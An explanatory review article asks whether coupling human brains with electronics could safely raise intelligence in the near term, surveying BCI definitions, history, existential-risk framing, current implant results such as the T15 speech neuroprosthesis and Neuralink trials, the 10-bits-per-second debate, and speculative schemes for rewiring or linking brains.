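# Is merging humans with electronics a safe near-term route to greater intelligence?

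## What merging with electronics means and what "existentially safe" asks

Intelligence augmentation, which some authors call human intelligence amplification, means raising humans' ability to solve problems by thinking. One way to attempt it is to join a human brain to electronics so closely that the two think and act as a coupled system. Supporters hope that coupled humans could outthink unaided ones within ten or fifteen years, before any method that starts with embryos could produce results. Others fear that such a hybrid could itself endanger humanity, or that it would hasten the arrival of an AI that does.

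Augmentation covers more than changes to the brain. *AI as IA* (Erler and Müller, 2025) divides augmentation into enhancements, which alter how a person functions, and tools, which do a job on the person's behalf. A calculator is a tool because it multiplies correctly without making its owner any better at arithmetic. A headset that stimulates the brain to sharpen attention therefore counts as augmentation, and so does one that only alerts its wearer when attention has wandered.

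People also differ widely in how much augmentation they have in mind. In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who works on human intelligence amplification and writes as tsvibt, sets the target at many people seven standard deviations above the mean. On a bell curve, about one person in a trillion reaches that level, and fewer than a trillion people have ever lived. Benson-Tilsen's reason is that making advanced AI safe probably requires solving philosophical problems that no one now alive could solve in the time available. Smaller gains are called weak amplification.

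Electronics is one of several routes to greater intelligence. The genetic route edits or selects genes, either in embryos or in adult brain cells. Benson-Tilsen thinks the embryo approach will work, but its benefits arrive only after the child grows up. The likely gain from changing adult brain cells is smaller. The pharmacological route would use drugs or signalling molecules to switch on useful brain states, such as a child's capacity to learn, with side effects that nobody can yet predict. Whole brain emulation would scan a particular brain and run a working copy of it in software. Benson-Tilsen thinks it is the most likely of these routes to cause value drift, a change in what a person or system cares about that it would not have endorsed beforehand. The electronic route keeps the living adult brain and adds hardware to it. The *Overview* calls ordinary links between brain and computer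 "weaksauce" but is more hopeful about using electronics to connect brain tissue to other brain tissue.

### Reading, writing and closing the loop

A brain-computer interface (BCI) is a device that carries signals directly between a brain and a computer. In the most familiar kind, the user imagines an action, such as moving a hand, and sensors pick up the electrical activity of brain cells or the accompanying changes in blood flow and oxygen. Software then decodes the intention and sends a command to a cursor or a robotic arm. *Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2024), from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes these steps and notes that specialists have no agreed definition of a BCI. The GAO study excludes devices that stimulate the brain. The US National Library of Medicine's entry *Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2013) includes some of them, because its definition allows the software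 to send a feedback signal to the brain. This difference matters here because many of the more alarming scenarios need a device that can change a brain as well as observe it.

BCIs can be implanted or worn. Surgeons place most implanted BCIs in, on or near the surface of the brain, though one type goes in through a vein in the neck. Worn BCIs are caps or headbands that require no surgery, but they can't pick out single neurons because scalp, fat and skull lie between the sensors and the brain.

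Interfaces also differ in the direction of the signal. Read access means measuring brain activity, and write access means changing it by stimulation. A BCI that moves a cursor needs only read access. Write access is already in medical use, in cochlear implants that restore hearing by stimulating the auditory nerve and in deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease. It doesn't always require surgery, since magnetic pulses and weak electric currents can act on the brain through the skull. Even the eyes are a crude write channel, since a strobe light can set off a seizure in a susceptible person.

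A device that can both read and stimulate the brain can run as a closed loop. It reads the brain's activity, stimulates in response, then reads again and adjusts, much as a thermostat does with a room. An open-loop stimulator delivers the same pulses whatever the brain is doing. *Superintelligence, Superintimate* (2026), an essay on AI in neural interfaces, predicts that AI-driven closed-loop systems will become one of the most transformative uses of AI within a decade, benefiting patients whose disorders resist medical treatment, among others. Unlike a fixed stimulator, a learning algorithm in the loop will push the brain toward whatever target its designers chose, and that target may be a bad one.

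### How close is close?

*Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment* (2021), by the pseudonymous writer niplav, describes a spectrum that runs from biological humans, through humans with BCIs and whole brain emulations, to AI systems that merely imitate humans. Phones and chatbots belong near the beginning. A phone exchanges information with its owner through eyes and fingers, and the owner does most of the thinking. A chatbot uses the same slow channel but may supply the plan or the argument. An implant opens a new channel. If it can both read from and write to the brain, and connects the brain to software that reasons, the result is a coupled system in the full sense. An emulation has no biological brain left to couple. niplav suggests that trustworthiness tends to fall along the spectrum, and that in unfamiliar situations an imitation of a human deserves much less trust than an emulation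 of a real one.

But the scale mixes two quantities: how directly the machine connects to the nervous system, and how much of the thinking it does. A cochlear implant has electrodes against a nerve but does none of its owner's reasoning, while a chatbot used through a keyboard may do most of it. Someone who hands every decision to a chatbot has arguably gone further toward a merger than someone who moves a cursor through a thousand electrodes. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, seems to agree, since he has listed close friendship with a chatbot as one form a "merge" could take.

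Robert Long's *Using Brain-Computer Interfaces to get more data for AI alignment* (2021) sorts the strategic uses of BCIs into three categories, adapted from an unpublished draft by Borg and Sandberg.

The first is enhancement. BCIs could give people new senses or better cognition, which could produce more capable AI researchers, among other things. The second is the merge, the proposal that humans join with AI so that it doesn't leave them behind or overpower them. Elon Musk has said this is the purpose of Neuralink, his implant company. Long finds it unclear what the merge proposals mean, and reports that the idea is unpopular among people who work on AI safety. niplav looked for a clear written account of how merging would lead to good outcomes from AI and could not find one.

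Long himself is interested in the third use, as an aid to alignment. Alignment is the problem of making a powerful mind reliably pursue goals that are good for humans, and several proposed methods depend on teaching an AI how humans think or what they value. Brain recordings might supply more of that information than speech or typing can. Developers could train a model to imitate both a person's sentences and some of the brain activity behind them, hoping it would reason more like that person. Or they could replace a human judge's yes or no with a richer signal of approval. A reader commenting on Long's essay pointed out that one answer might then carry separate scores for approval, disgust, amusement and so on, which nobody could report all at once by introspection. Somebody would still have to work out which brain signal indicates disgust, and some of the relevant structures lie deep in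 the brain. Long calls all these ideas very sketchy.

Uses that only read brain signals change humans least and are the easiest to try, because they need much less advanced hardware. Long thinks existing wearable devices might be enough. Enhancement and merging also require writing signals to the brain, and in Long's judgement any large gain would take breakthroughs in implant materials and surgery.

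### From Licklider to Vinge

People hoped for a partnership between brains and computers before any of these devices existed. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider took as his model the fig tree and the insect that pollinates it. The tree needs the insect to reproduce, and the insect needs the tree for food. He hoped that brains and computers would before long be "coupled together very tightly" and think as no human brain ever had. His proposal involved no electrodes and relied on shared computers, better memory and better programming languages.

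The argument rested on Licklider's 1957 record of his own working hours. He found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think, by looking things up, calculating and plotting graphs. Machines could take over that work, he argued, while humans set the goals, formed the hypotheses and judged the results.

Two of Licklider's qualifications still hold up. Humans would set the goals "at least in the early years", and the partnership would probably be temporary. He was willing to concede that machines alone would one day dominate thinking. An Air Force study had estimated that machines would not do significant military problem-solving before 1980. On that basis, Licklider allowed five years to develop the symbiosis and fifteen to use it, but added that the fifteen might be ten or 500. Whether coupling with machines gives humans a lasting role or only a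 temporary one is still disputed.

IEEE's *Intelligence Amplification*, an engineering reference article, traces the idea of amplifying intelligence partly to the cybernetician Ross Ashby's law of requisite variety, which holds that a controller needs at least as wide a range of responses as the system it regulates. An unaided human has too narrow a range for a complex world, and computers can widen it somewhat. From the early 1960s, Douglas Engelbart's laboratory at the research institute SRI built software and developed new ways of organising the people who used it, on the view that tools alone would not make anyone more intelligent.

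In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge named four ways superhuman minds might arise: computers could become superhumanly intelligent, large networks and their users could "wake up" as a single entity, biology could improve the human brain, or interfaces could become so intimate that their users would count as superhuman. Vinge called the paths through networks and interfaces Intelligence Amplification. He thought they were very likely easier than building an AI, because evolution has already solved the hardest development problems in humans.

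Vinge was more cautious about connecting brains to computers. He thought a link of 100 bits per second would greatly help a stroke victim, and that tapping the optic nerve might provide about a million bits per second. But he considered adding a fast channel to those the brain already has "vastly more intractable".

Vinge had also hoped that amplification would be clearly safer, but he was not convinced. He thought amplifying individuals would create "a rather sinister elite". Humans evolved as rivals over millions of years, so a mind built from scratch might be kinder than an amplified human one. His objection is a reason to doubt that a superhuman mind would be safe just because it began as a person.

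### Dangerous to whom?

Superintelligence means a mind far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. The standard definition, which Erler and Müller quote from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, doesn't specify how such a mind is built, so a sufficiently augmented human would qualify. Alignment is therefore a problem for humans coupled to electronics as well as for machines, and it has no accepted solution for either. Trial and error may not provide one. *HIA and X-risk part 1* (tsvibt, 2025) argues that a first failure with a mind powerful enough to kill everyone would leave nobody to try again.

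An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of the permanent loss of most of humanity's future prospects. A permanent world tyranny would count, even if it killed few people. Rafferty (2021), in the *Journal of Futures Studies*, adds two terms. A risk factor makes an existential catastrophe more likely without being one. For example, conventional war between great powers would probably not end humanity, but it raises the odds of a nuclear war that might. A security factor, such as good international governance, makes an existential catastrophe less likely. Coupling humans with electronics could turn out to be a risk factor or a security factor.

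Most writing on the safety of BCIs concerns risks to users and society rather than existential risk. An implant can cause infection, bleeding, scarring or brain damage. The social worries are about employers monitoring attention, unequal access and the loss of mental privacy. UNESCO's member states adopted a Recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology in November 2025. *The Ethics of Neurotechnology*, a brochure from the UK National Commission for UNESCO that introduces the Recommendation, lists privacy, autonomy, fairness and misuse among the concerns.

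Harm at one of these levels doesn't reliably predict harm at another. A cochlear implant carries the risks of surgery, but Rafferty thinks such implants are incredibly unlikely to affect any existential risk. Conversely, a dictatorship could require every citizen to wear a comfortable headset with no side effects so that it can detect disloyal thoughts. A flawless implant could also double the output of researchers who are building an AI they cannot control. Medical regulators might well approve both devices, because they judge whether a device is safe and effective for the patient.

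Coupling can change existential risk directly, or indirectly through its effect on AI development. Augmented humans might acquire great power and bad goals, or others, such as a government or an AI, might gain control of them through the device. In AI development, smarter humans might solve alignment, or see the danger sooner and hold back, but they might equally build dangerous AI faster.

A fair test of "existentially safe" has to combine the direct risk from coupling brains to machines with its effect on the risk from AI, then compare the total with the risk without coupling. Suppose, for illustration, that AI carries a 20 per cent chance of existential catastrophe without coupling, and that coupled researchers would cut this to 15 per cent. Let *d* be the chance that coupled systems themselves cause a catastrophe. If the two dangers are independent, the chance of avoiding catastrophe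 is 0.80 without coupling and 0.85 × (1 − *d*) with it, so coupling lowers the total risk only if *d* is below about 6 per cent. If coupling leaves the risk from AI unchanged, or raises it, any *d* above zero makes matters worse. Nobody has good estimates for these quantities, so people who agree about the hardware can still disagree about the project. Someone who thinks AI is very likely to go wrong, and smarter humans are very likely to prevent it, will accept a good deal of direct risk.

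This leaves open whether engineers can build a coupled system in the near term. Even if they can, people disagree about whether they should. Some would wait for a theory of alignment, while others think AI is moving too fast for that. But what engineers can build, and how soon, limits the possible benefits and risks. A device that arrives after superintelligence cannot help anyone prepare for it, and one that adds little to its wearer's thinking will neither make the wearer dangerously powerful nor do much for alignment research. Control by outsiders would still be a risk with such a device, because a government could use one that reads the brain well to detect disloyalty even if it made no one smarter.

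## What present devices can read from and write to a brain

The best implants now read the brain well enough for a paralysed man to hold a full-time job. Devices that write to the brain are much cruder, and neither kind has raised a healthy person's general reasoning above normal.

### One signal, from neuron to screen

The man, whom researchers call T15, has ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles. Strangers can no longer understand his speech. Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues (2026) followed him at home for nearly two years in *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface*. Their description of the equipment lets us trace a signal from his brain to a screen and see what information is lost along the way.

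The speech motor cortex is the patch of brain surface that controls the lips, tongue and larynx. When T15 tries to speak, neurons there fire brief electrical pulses called spikes. Surgeons placed four arrays in this area, each with 64 needle electrodes 1.5 millimetres long. An electrode picks up spikes from the few cells near its tip. A human brain has roughly a hundred billion neurons, so 256 electrodes miss nearly all of them. Inserting the needles also destroys tissue. The neuroscientist Markus Meister calls the number of neurons killed for each one recorded the "butcher number", which is about 200 for arrays of this kind.

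Wires carry the signal out through the skin to an amplifier, and the system measures the voltage on every electrode 30,000 times a second, or about 7.7 million measurements a second in total. Software then strips out the slow waves, subtracts the noise that neighbouring electrodes share, and reduces the rest to about 25,000 numbers a second. It produces two numbers per electrode every 20 milliseconds: how often the voltage crossed a threshold, and how much power the spikes carried. This step discards the shape of each spike, and with it most of the evidence about which cell fired.

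A neural network, the decoder, turns those numbers into probabilities for the 39 speech sounds of American English, updating them every 80 milliseconds. Language models then pick the most likely string of words from a vocabulary of 125,000. After T15 stops speaking, the newer version of the system typically takes another 1.8 seconds to finalize the sentence. The output is a little under one word per second.

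Some of the accuracy comes from the language models, which predict likely English, rather than from T15's brain. The models fill gaps in a noisy signal, but they can also produce a fluent sentence that he did not intend. He marked one output, "he was also creating a video game for killer whales", as only "mostly correct".

Stimulation reverses the steps of recording. A computer sets a pattern of pulses, a stimulator turns it into current, and an electrode delivers the current to the tissue. The current spreads and excites all the cells and passing fibres within reach at once, whereas the brain's own signals depend on which cells fire and when. So an electrode that can record a single neuron usually can't activate that neuron alone.

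### How well implants read speech and movement

T15 used his system for more than 3,800 hours with no researcher present and produced nearly two million words, at an average of 56 words a minute. Before the implant, he managed six or seven words a minute with a head-controlled mouse or an expert interpreter. When Card and colleagues asked him to repeat sentences shown on a screen, the decoder got more than 99 per cent of the words right. Two years earlier, in *An accurate and rapidly calibrating speech neuroprosthesis* (2024), his sustained accuracy was 97.5 per cent.

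Ordinary conversation was harder to decode. T15 rated 53 per cent of his 183,060 sentences as fully correct when first decoded, corrected another 13 per cent himself, and marked 26 per cent as mostly correct. Accuracy was also lower at higher speed. In tests with an earlier decoder, it exceeded 99 per cent at about 31 words a minute when he tried to voice the words, and fell to 96.5 per cent at about 50 words a minute when he mouthed them silently.

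The same electrodes let him move a cursor by imagining hand movements. His score, in bits per second, combines how fast he hit targets with how many targets he had to choose from. A bit is the information in one choice between two equally likely options. With small targets, the implant scored 2.9 bits per second and an eye tracker scored 0.8. With large targets, the eye tracker, which needs no surgery, scored 2.6 and the implant scored 1.7.

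After 19 months, more than 90 per cent of the electrodes on each array could still pick up spikes. But these results come from one man, who had wires through his skin and a cart of computers beside him. His carers needed about 20 minutes a day to set the system up.

T15's decoder works on attempted speech, in which he tries to move his mouth. Inner speech, the silent talk that many people hear in their heads, is closer to what people usually mean by thought. *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses* (Kunz, Krasa and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of inner speech in four people with implants, including T15. It found that an imagined word produces a weaker version of the pattern for the same word attempted aloud. Three of the four then imagined saying set sentences while a decoder worked in real time. The decoder got between 14 and 33 per cent of the words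 wrong with a 50-word vocabulary, and between 26 and 54 per cent wrong with a 125,000-word vocabulary, which two of them tried.

Kunz and colleagues also tested whether they could detect inner speech that participants had not been asked to produce. Two participants counted coloured shapes on a screen, without instructions to use words, and a decoder limited to number words produced rising numbers as they counted. When participants were asked to think about something open-ended, such as a favourite film quotation, the output was mostly gibberish, and the team could not decode complete, intelligible sentences. The researchers also built a safeguard that activated the decoder only when the user imagined a keyword, and it worked correctly in 98.75 per cent of tests with one participant.

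These implants therefore read plans for words and movements, in people who mostly cooperate. Reading an argument that someone is still working out, or a judgement they have not put into words, is a different task, and speech motor cortex may not be the right place to look for either.

### Companies and national programmes

Neuralink's implant is wireless and leaves nothing protruding from the skin. In *The Merge*, Vance describes how a surgeon removed a disc of skull from the first recipient, Noland Arbaugh, in January 2024, and a robot sewed fine threads carrying 1,024 electrodes into his motor cortex. Some of the threads slipped out of the brain in the following weeks, and Neuralink recovered the lost performance by changing its software.

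Neuralink reported 21 trial participants in January 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Musk Announces Neuralink With 3X Capability*. The number had reached 26 by June, according to *Neuralink Reaches 26th Patient in Ongoing Brain-Computer Interface Trials*, a blog post by the retailer Basenor. Seven people have joined the British arm, according to UCLH BRC's *Seven patients now participating in Neuralink trial*. Participants control computers and robotic arms. In July the company released a video of a participant steering a powered wheelchair. The Chinese technology outlet 钛媒体 treated the video as a sign of feasibility rather than clinical proof in *420亿估值背后* (2026).

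Several Neuralink users have exceeded 10 bits per second with a cursor, compared with 8 to 10 for able-bodied people with a mouse, according to *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026) on Tesla North, an enthusiast site relaying the company's numbers. But mouse users scored only 4.8 to 6.4 in *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse* (2026). The task and the scoring affect the result considerably, so comparing Neuralink's 10 with T15's 2.9 does not show that one device is three times better. A device that only matches a mouse offers no gain to people who can already use one, although it greatly helps those who can't.

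Neuralink's speech trial, VOICE, began in October 2025 and is due to finish in October 2028, according to FDAAA TrialsTracker's *NCT07224256*. Myle reports in *Neuralink's Brain Implant Turned Imagined Speech Into Audible Words* that one participant's imagined speech came out in a synthetic copy of their voice from before their illness. Neuralink has not yet published the error rates in a journal.

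Other companies accept a weaker signal in return for less invasive surgery. Synchron threads a mesh tube with 16 electrodes through a vein in the neck until it rests beside the motor cortex. Six people in its US trial went a year without the device causing death or lasting additional disability, but with so few electrodes, all outside the brain tissue, it allows little beyond clicks and simple selections. Precision Neuroscience lays a thin film with 1,024 electrodes on the brain's surface, and in April 2025 US regulators cleared it for use for up to 30 days at a time. Surface electrodes can give very stable signals. In *Stable Decoding from a Speech BCI Enables Control* (2023), a man with ALS operated computer programs for three months with six spoken commands, far fewer than the 125,000 words described earlier. The decoder identified about 91 per cent of the commands correctly without any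 retraining.

Paradromics, like Neuralink, puts electrodes inside the cortex. Its device has 421 electrodes. In November 2025, US regulators approved a first long-term trial of the device, aimed at speech.

China has programmes of both kinds. NEO, from Tsinghua University, has eight electrodes that rest on the brain's outer membrane, and from 2023 it helped paralysed people grasp objects with a powered glove. In March 2025 a Shanghai team put flexible electrodes into the cortex of a man who had lost all four limbs, and he learned to play chess and racing games using the implant. Arbaugh could do similar things a year earlier.

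### Reading from outside the skull

Most healthy people will not accept brain surgery to move a cursor faster, so a mass market would need a device that works from outside the skull. The usual method, electroencephalography (EEG), measures voltage on the scalp, where the activity of millions of neurons blends together. Brainfingers, a headband that reads signals from the brain, forehead muscles and eyes, reached 0.3 to 0.5 bits per second in a comparison with a computer mouse, less than a tenth of the mouse's score.

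Better sensors exist, but they are large. Magnetoencephalography uses an expensive, cumbersome machine to record the brain's faint magnetic fields. *Cortical activity increases in speech motor areas* (2026) reports that researchers have used it to tell five imagined phrases apart with accuracy well above chance. Functional MRI tracks blood flow, which lags seconds behind neural activity. One team has used it to recover the rough meaning of continuous language, but *Superintelligence, Superintimate* notes that the decoder needed long training on each person and failed when people deliberately thought of something else.

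Ultrasound can reach deep structures, measure blood flow and stimulate tissue. Its resolution is roughly a tenth of a millimetre at best, too coarse for single neurons, and bone distorts the beam. Merge Labs, which Sam Altman co-founded and which launched in January 2026 with about $250 million, hopes to get round these limits by connecting with neurons through engineered molecules and ultrasound instead of electrodes. If that worked, it would change the outlook, because molecules could in principle reach far more cells than electrodes can. At its launch, the company described a research programme but had no human results.

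### Writing to the brain

Devices write to the brain best where the nervous system normally receives signals from outside. The auditory nerve has about 31,000 fibres (Xie and Alanwar, 2026, *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*), and a cochlear implant replaces its normal input with about 20 electrodes. Many users still learn to follow speech, because the brain gradually adapts to the unfamiliar input.

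Sight has been harder, but a trial by Frank Holz and colleagues, published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in October 2025, clearly succeeded. The patients had lost their central vision to macular degeneration. Surgeons slid a two-millimetre chip under the retina, and camera glasses projected infrared images onto it. Of the 32 people who completed a year, 26 could read at least two more lines on an eye chart than before.

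Stimulating the visual cortex directly would help people whose eyes or optic nerves no longer work. So far volunteers have mostly seen points of light, which they can sometimes combine into simple shapes or letters. Neuralink's *Clinical Trials* page lists a vision study of this kind as upcoming, while its control and speech studies are active. The most recent milestone it gives is an implant in a blind cat called Kaya.

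Touch feedback can help a person use a brain-controlled robotic arm faster. Sharlene Flesher and colleagues (2021) worked with a paralysed man who moved a robotic arm through electrodes in his motor cortex. When they also stimulated the part of his brain that represents the hand, so that he felt the robot's grip, his typical time on a set of grasping tasks fell from 21 seconds to 10. The study had one participant, and the improvement came from restoring a sense he had lost.

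Some deep brain stimulators for Parkinson's disease now run as closed loops, adjusting their pulses to the strength of an abnormal brain rhythm. This helps patients, but the loop may read and set only one quantity, and stimulation can also affect mood.

The studies closest to augmenting thought concern memory. The hippocampus, a structure deep in each side of the brain, helps to form new memories. Robert Hampson and colleagues (2018) worked with a small group of epilepsy patients who already had electrodes there to locate their seizures. Each patient saw an image, waited, and then picked it out from several others. The team modelled mathematically how activity in one part of the hippocampus predicts firing in the next part when the patient goes on to remember correctly. They then stimulated the second part with the predicted pattern while the patient studied a new image. Performance improved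 by about 37 per cent on the immediate test and about 35 per cent on a later test of which images the patient recognised.

Those are large effects, but they are relative improvements on one kind of task. In a follow-up, Brent Roeder and colleagues (2024) tested 14 epilepsy patients with fixed stimulation patterns meant to help them remember particular categories of image, such as animals or buildings. Memory changed significantly in about 22 per cent of the combinations of patient and category, and improvements outnumbered declines by only about two to one. Among patients with impaired memory who received stimulation on both sides of the brain, the ratio was more than four to one. A method that sometimes makes memory worse might be worth trying for someone with a brain injury, but it is not worth the risk for a healthy scientist. The technique strengthens the patient's own encoding of an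 image and cannot insert a memory or a body of knowledge.

Inserting a skill may be harder still. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, gives the example of copying a pianist's brain activity into another person. The pattern would have to fit the recipient's hands, muscles, hearing and habits of correcting errors, all of which differ from the pianist's. Jiang thinks stimulation could speed up practice but probably couldn't replace it.

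### Ten bits per second

Musk argues for the merge on the grounds that humans have "a bandwidth problem" because fingers are too slow for a partnership with AI. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, argue that fingers are not the bottleneck. They estimate that human behaviour carries about 10 bits per second whether a person is typing, talking, playing a video game or memorising cards. Meister told The Transmitter that one can think of the figure as the number of yes-or-no decisions a person makes in a second.

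To get the figure, they count the actions a person could have taken, then discount whatever was predictable or irrelevant to the task. A skilled typist produces 120 words a minute. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so

$$2\ \frac{\text{words}}{\text{second}} \times 5\ \frac{\text{characters}}{\text{word}} \times 1\ \frac{\text{bit}}{\text{character}} = 10\ \frac{\text{bits}}{\text{second}}$$

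To check whether the fingers limit a typist's speed, Zheng and Meister looked at people who solve a Rubik's cube blindfolded. The solver first studies the cube and then turns it without looking, which separates taking in information from acting on it. A cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so identifying one takes about 65 bits. A record holder took in the arrangement in about 5.5 seconds, or about 12 bits per second. The record for memorising a shuffled pack of cards was about 18 bits per second.

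The figure of 10 bits per second is a rough average. Zheng and Meister list about 7 for expert Tetris, 39 for speech across 17 languages and 28 to 45 for reading. Even 45 is tiny compared with what the senses collect. The light-sensitive cone cells of one eye can transmit about 1.6 billion bits per second. A single neuron in the cortex carries about 10, the same as the whole person. Nobody knows why a brain with so many neurons produces such a low rate.

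The calculation used for the typist puts T15's 56 words a minute at a little under 5 bits per second. A perfect speech decoder might bring him up to a comfortable speaking pace of 160 words a minute, roughly three times as fast. On Zheng and Meister's account, more electrodes would not help him go beyond that, because he would be limited by how fast he could think of what to say. They suggest that Musk use a telephone instead of an implant, because they predict that his brain would also communicate at about 10 bits per second.

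Paradromics, which promotes high data rates, published a rebuttal, *Why Brain Speed Doesn’t Limit BCI Potential*. It calculates a rate of 465 bits per second from 14 groups of joints with ten possible positions each, sampled ten times a second. This assumes that every joint can jump to any position at any instant. Real joints move smoothly and together, so their positions are mostly predictable from the previous ones, and Zheng and Meister's method is designed to remove that kind of redundancy. The company argues more convincingly that hearing a description of the Grand Canyon is a poor substitute for seeing it. That is a good reason to give blind people a rich visual signal, but it isn't evidence that anyone could think faster. Zheng and Meister were too quick to recommend spoken descriptions instead of retinal implants, which they judged a failure a year before Holz's trial.

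The neuroscientists Sauerbrei and Pruszynski raise a more serious objection. As Xie and Alanwar summarise it, the limit seems to hold for deliberate thought but not for the unconscious control of movement, which occupies most of the nervous system's neurons. Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that including these unconscious signals would give a vastly higher rate, but he called the case for conscious tasks "pretty airtight". Conscious tasks matter most for intelligence augmentation. *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task* (2016) estimates an even lower rate, 3 to 4 bits per second, for the mental control people use to choose a response.

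Jiang notes that all of the measurements rely on behaviour that passes through an ordinary body, so they can't rule out a faster stream of plans or meanings inside the head that an implant might tap. But a decoder that reads half-formed words also picks up words the person is about to reject, and someone still has to choose among them. Jiang expects real gains at first, as decoders make fewer errors and predict more of what the user wants, and then diminishing returns. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador told Scientific American that perhaps "no amount of neural engineering" could get past the limit.

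The estimate weakens the simplest case for merging, which is that a wider channel out of the head would by itself make thinking faster. It has much less bearing on whether merging could make thinking better. A chess grandmaster and a beginner both convey only a few bits when they choose a move, but they differ in the thinking they do beforehand. Electronics that took over some of that thinking could matter a great deal even at 10 bits per second, though how many connections they would require is a separate problem.

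### Whether any device has made a healthy person smarter

None of these devices has been shown to improve general reasoning. The implant recipients described here had paralysis, epilepsy, blindness or another serious condition, and the researchers measured words, clicks, grasping, sight or memory for images. T15 can express his thoughts much faster than before, but nobody has shown that his thinking improved.

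Healthy volunteers have tried stimulation through the scalp, with narrower results. In one of the stronger studies, Shrey Grover and colleagues (2022) applied weak alternating currents to 150 people aged 65 to 88, for 20 minutes a day on four consecutive days. Depending on the site and frequency of stimulation, participants became better at recalling words from either the beginning or the end of a list, and the benefit lasted at least a month. This is a real improvement, but only in older adults' word recall. To show a gain in general reasoning, a trial would have to compare real with sham stimulation on a wide range of unfamiliar problems and find that the advantage persisted after the novelty of the device wore off.

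## How coupling could raise intelligence, and how fast

No device has yet made a healthy person reason better, so the case for augmentation rests on mechanisms that nobody has properly tried in humans. Different proposals would connect the brain to a computer's memory, another part of the same brain, other people's brains, simulated brain tissue, or a device that intervenes when concentration fails. Some might work with the number of electrodes surgeons can implant today, while others may need a thousand times as many.

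### A computer as extra memory

In the most familiar proposal, electrodes pick up a request from the brain, a computer finds the answer, and other electrodes send it back. The user would have perfect recall and instant arithmetic. Thinking should improve because people can hold only a few things in mind at once, and they lose track of their reasoning when they stop to look something up.

Bostrom was unimpressed by this idea in *Superintelligence* (2014). He argued that anyone who wants a computer's memory can use a computer, at far less risk than brain surgery, and that the retina already sends the brain nearly 10 million bits per second. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want governments to halt AI research, agree in *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They point out that screens already deliver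 information from the internet to people's brains. A researcher interviewed in the University of Pennsylvania's *What are the main challenges in connecting brains to devices?* adds that people can see and read text much faster than they can understand it. Faster input would therefore not speed up understanding.

An implant could beat reading if it delivered knowledge already understood, but nobody knows how to do that. It would require knowing what Yudkowsky and Soares call the "data format" of thought, the way a brain encodes a belief, skill or experience in the activity of its neurons. New knowledge also has to connect with what the person already believes and can do. There may be no common format. *SRG 4*, a reading-group summary of Bostrom's chapter, explains that each brain represents concepts in its own way, so copying them from one brain to another looks infeasible. Bostrom concluded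 that a device able to make sense of the extra data would have to duplicate most of what a brain does. Its builders would then have a human-level AI, which they could run without implanting it in anyone.

This objection is much stronger against delivering knowledge than against delivering signals. Cochlear implant users learn an unfamiliar code without anyone working out how their brains encode sound, because they can repeatedly match what they hear to what happens around them. If a belief about French history were sent straight into the cortex, the person would have no such events to check it against.

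*Prosthetic connectivity* (tsvibt, 2022) gives a better reason to prefer electrodes to a screen. If a display had a thousand small squares, each showing one number from inside a powerful neural network, the viewer would have to find the squares that mattered at each moment, and to most people it would look like static. An electrode always delivers its number to the same few neurons, which might learn to use it. Benson-Tilsen also suggests recording the activity of many neurons during a promising thought and replaying it later to recover the state of mind. But the recording might capture too little of the thought, or the neurons might have changed their roles by then. Benson-Tilsen thinks most devices that feed computer data to the brain would be interesting as augmented reality but nowhere near worth the surgery.

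### New wiring inside one brain

Benson-Tilsen is more hopeful about connecting a brain to itself. Surgeons would put recording electrodes in one area of the cortex and stimulating electrodes in a distant one, then join the two sets by wire or radio. When a neuron beside a recording electrode fired, the device would excite neurons at the other end. No computer would have to interpret the signal, so nobody would need to know how the brain encodes it. The receiving neurons would learn to interpret it, as they do with signals from natural fibres.

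The argument for coupling brains to electronics starts with how much space the brain's wiring takes up. Axons, the fibres that carry signals between neurons, are bulky when they are long and fast. Together with their fatty sheaths, they fill about half of the human brain, compared with about a tenth of a rodent's. Benson-Tilsen infers that room for wiring became scarce as brains evolved, and guesses that metal wires would take up less. *A Connectomic Hypothesis for the Hominization of the Brain* supports the inference about scarce room. Lack of space keeps the number of connections per neuron roughly constant as brains get bigger, so larger brains are more sparsely connected. Two neurons picked at random from a human brain have about a one-in-a-million chance of being linked.

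It doesn't follow that an adult with more wiring would be smarter. The brain may already have all the long-range links it knows how to use. Epilepsy surgery provides some awkward evidence here. The corpus callosum, the bundle that joins the two halves of the brain, contains more than 200 million axons, and surgeons sometimes cut it to stop severe seizures from spreading. Afterwards the patients behave strangely in experiments that show a picture to only one half of the brain, but their scores on intelligence tests usually change little. If losing 200 million links costs so little, adding a million may not gain much. (The links within each half survive the operation, and they may matter more for reasoning.)

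A different version of the proposal would connect brain areas that have few or no direct links. Signals from the prefrontal cortex, which is heavily involved in planning and abstract thought, could go to the visual cortex, which might then detect patterns in the person's thinking as it does in images. It might also find nothing that the prefrontal cortex had missed. Or the motor areas, which are good at assembling small movements into long sequences, could learn to assemble thoughts. Benson-Tilsen suggests that tens of thousands of connections might be enough, because the areas being joined have so little direct connection to begin with.

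An electrode is also a poor substitute for a synapse, the junction where one neuron signals to another. At many synapses, the receiving neuron sends back signals that adjust the sender, which may be important for learning. A stimulating electrode sends nothing back, and it may not be able to reduce a neuron's activity as many natural connections do. Benson-Tilsen calls the scheme pure speculation and recommends many animal trials first.

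### Joining several people

The same hardware could link different brains. In a 2023 list of ideas for augmenting adults, Yudkowsky suggested trying to link people in clusters of 64 with Neuralink-style implants. The hope is that members of a cluster would exchange thoughts faster than speech allows, including hunches they could not put into words. Benson-Tilsen thinks linking brains might take only about a hundredth as many connections as adding wiring inside one brain, which makes it worth trying early. But two linked people are not one person with two brains, and Benson-Tilsen doubts they would be much better at philosophy.

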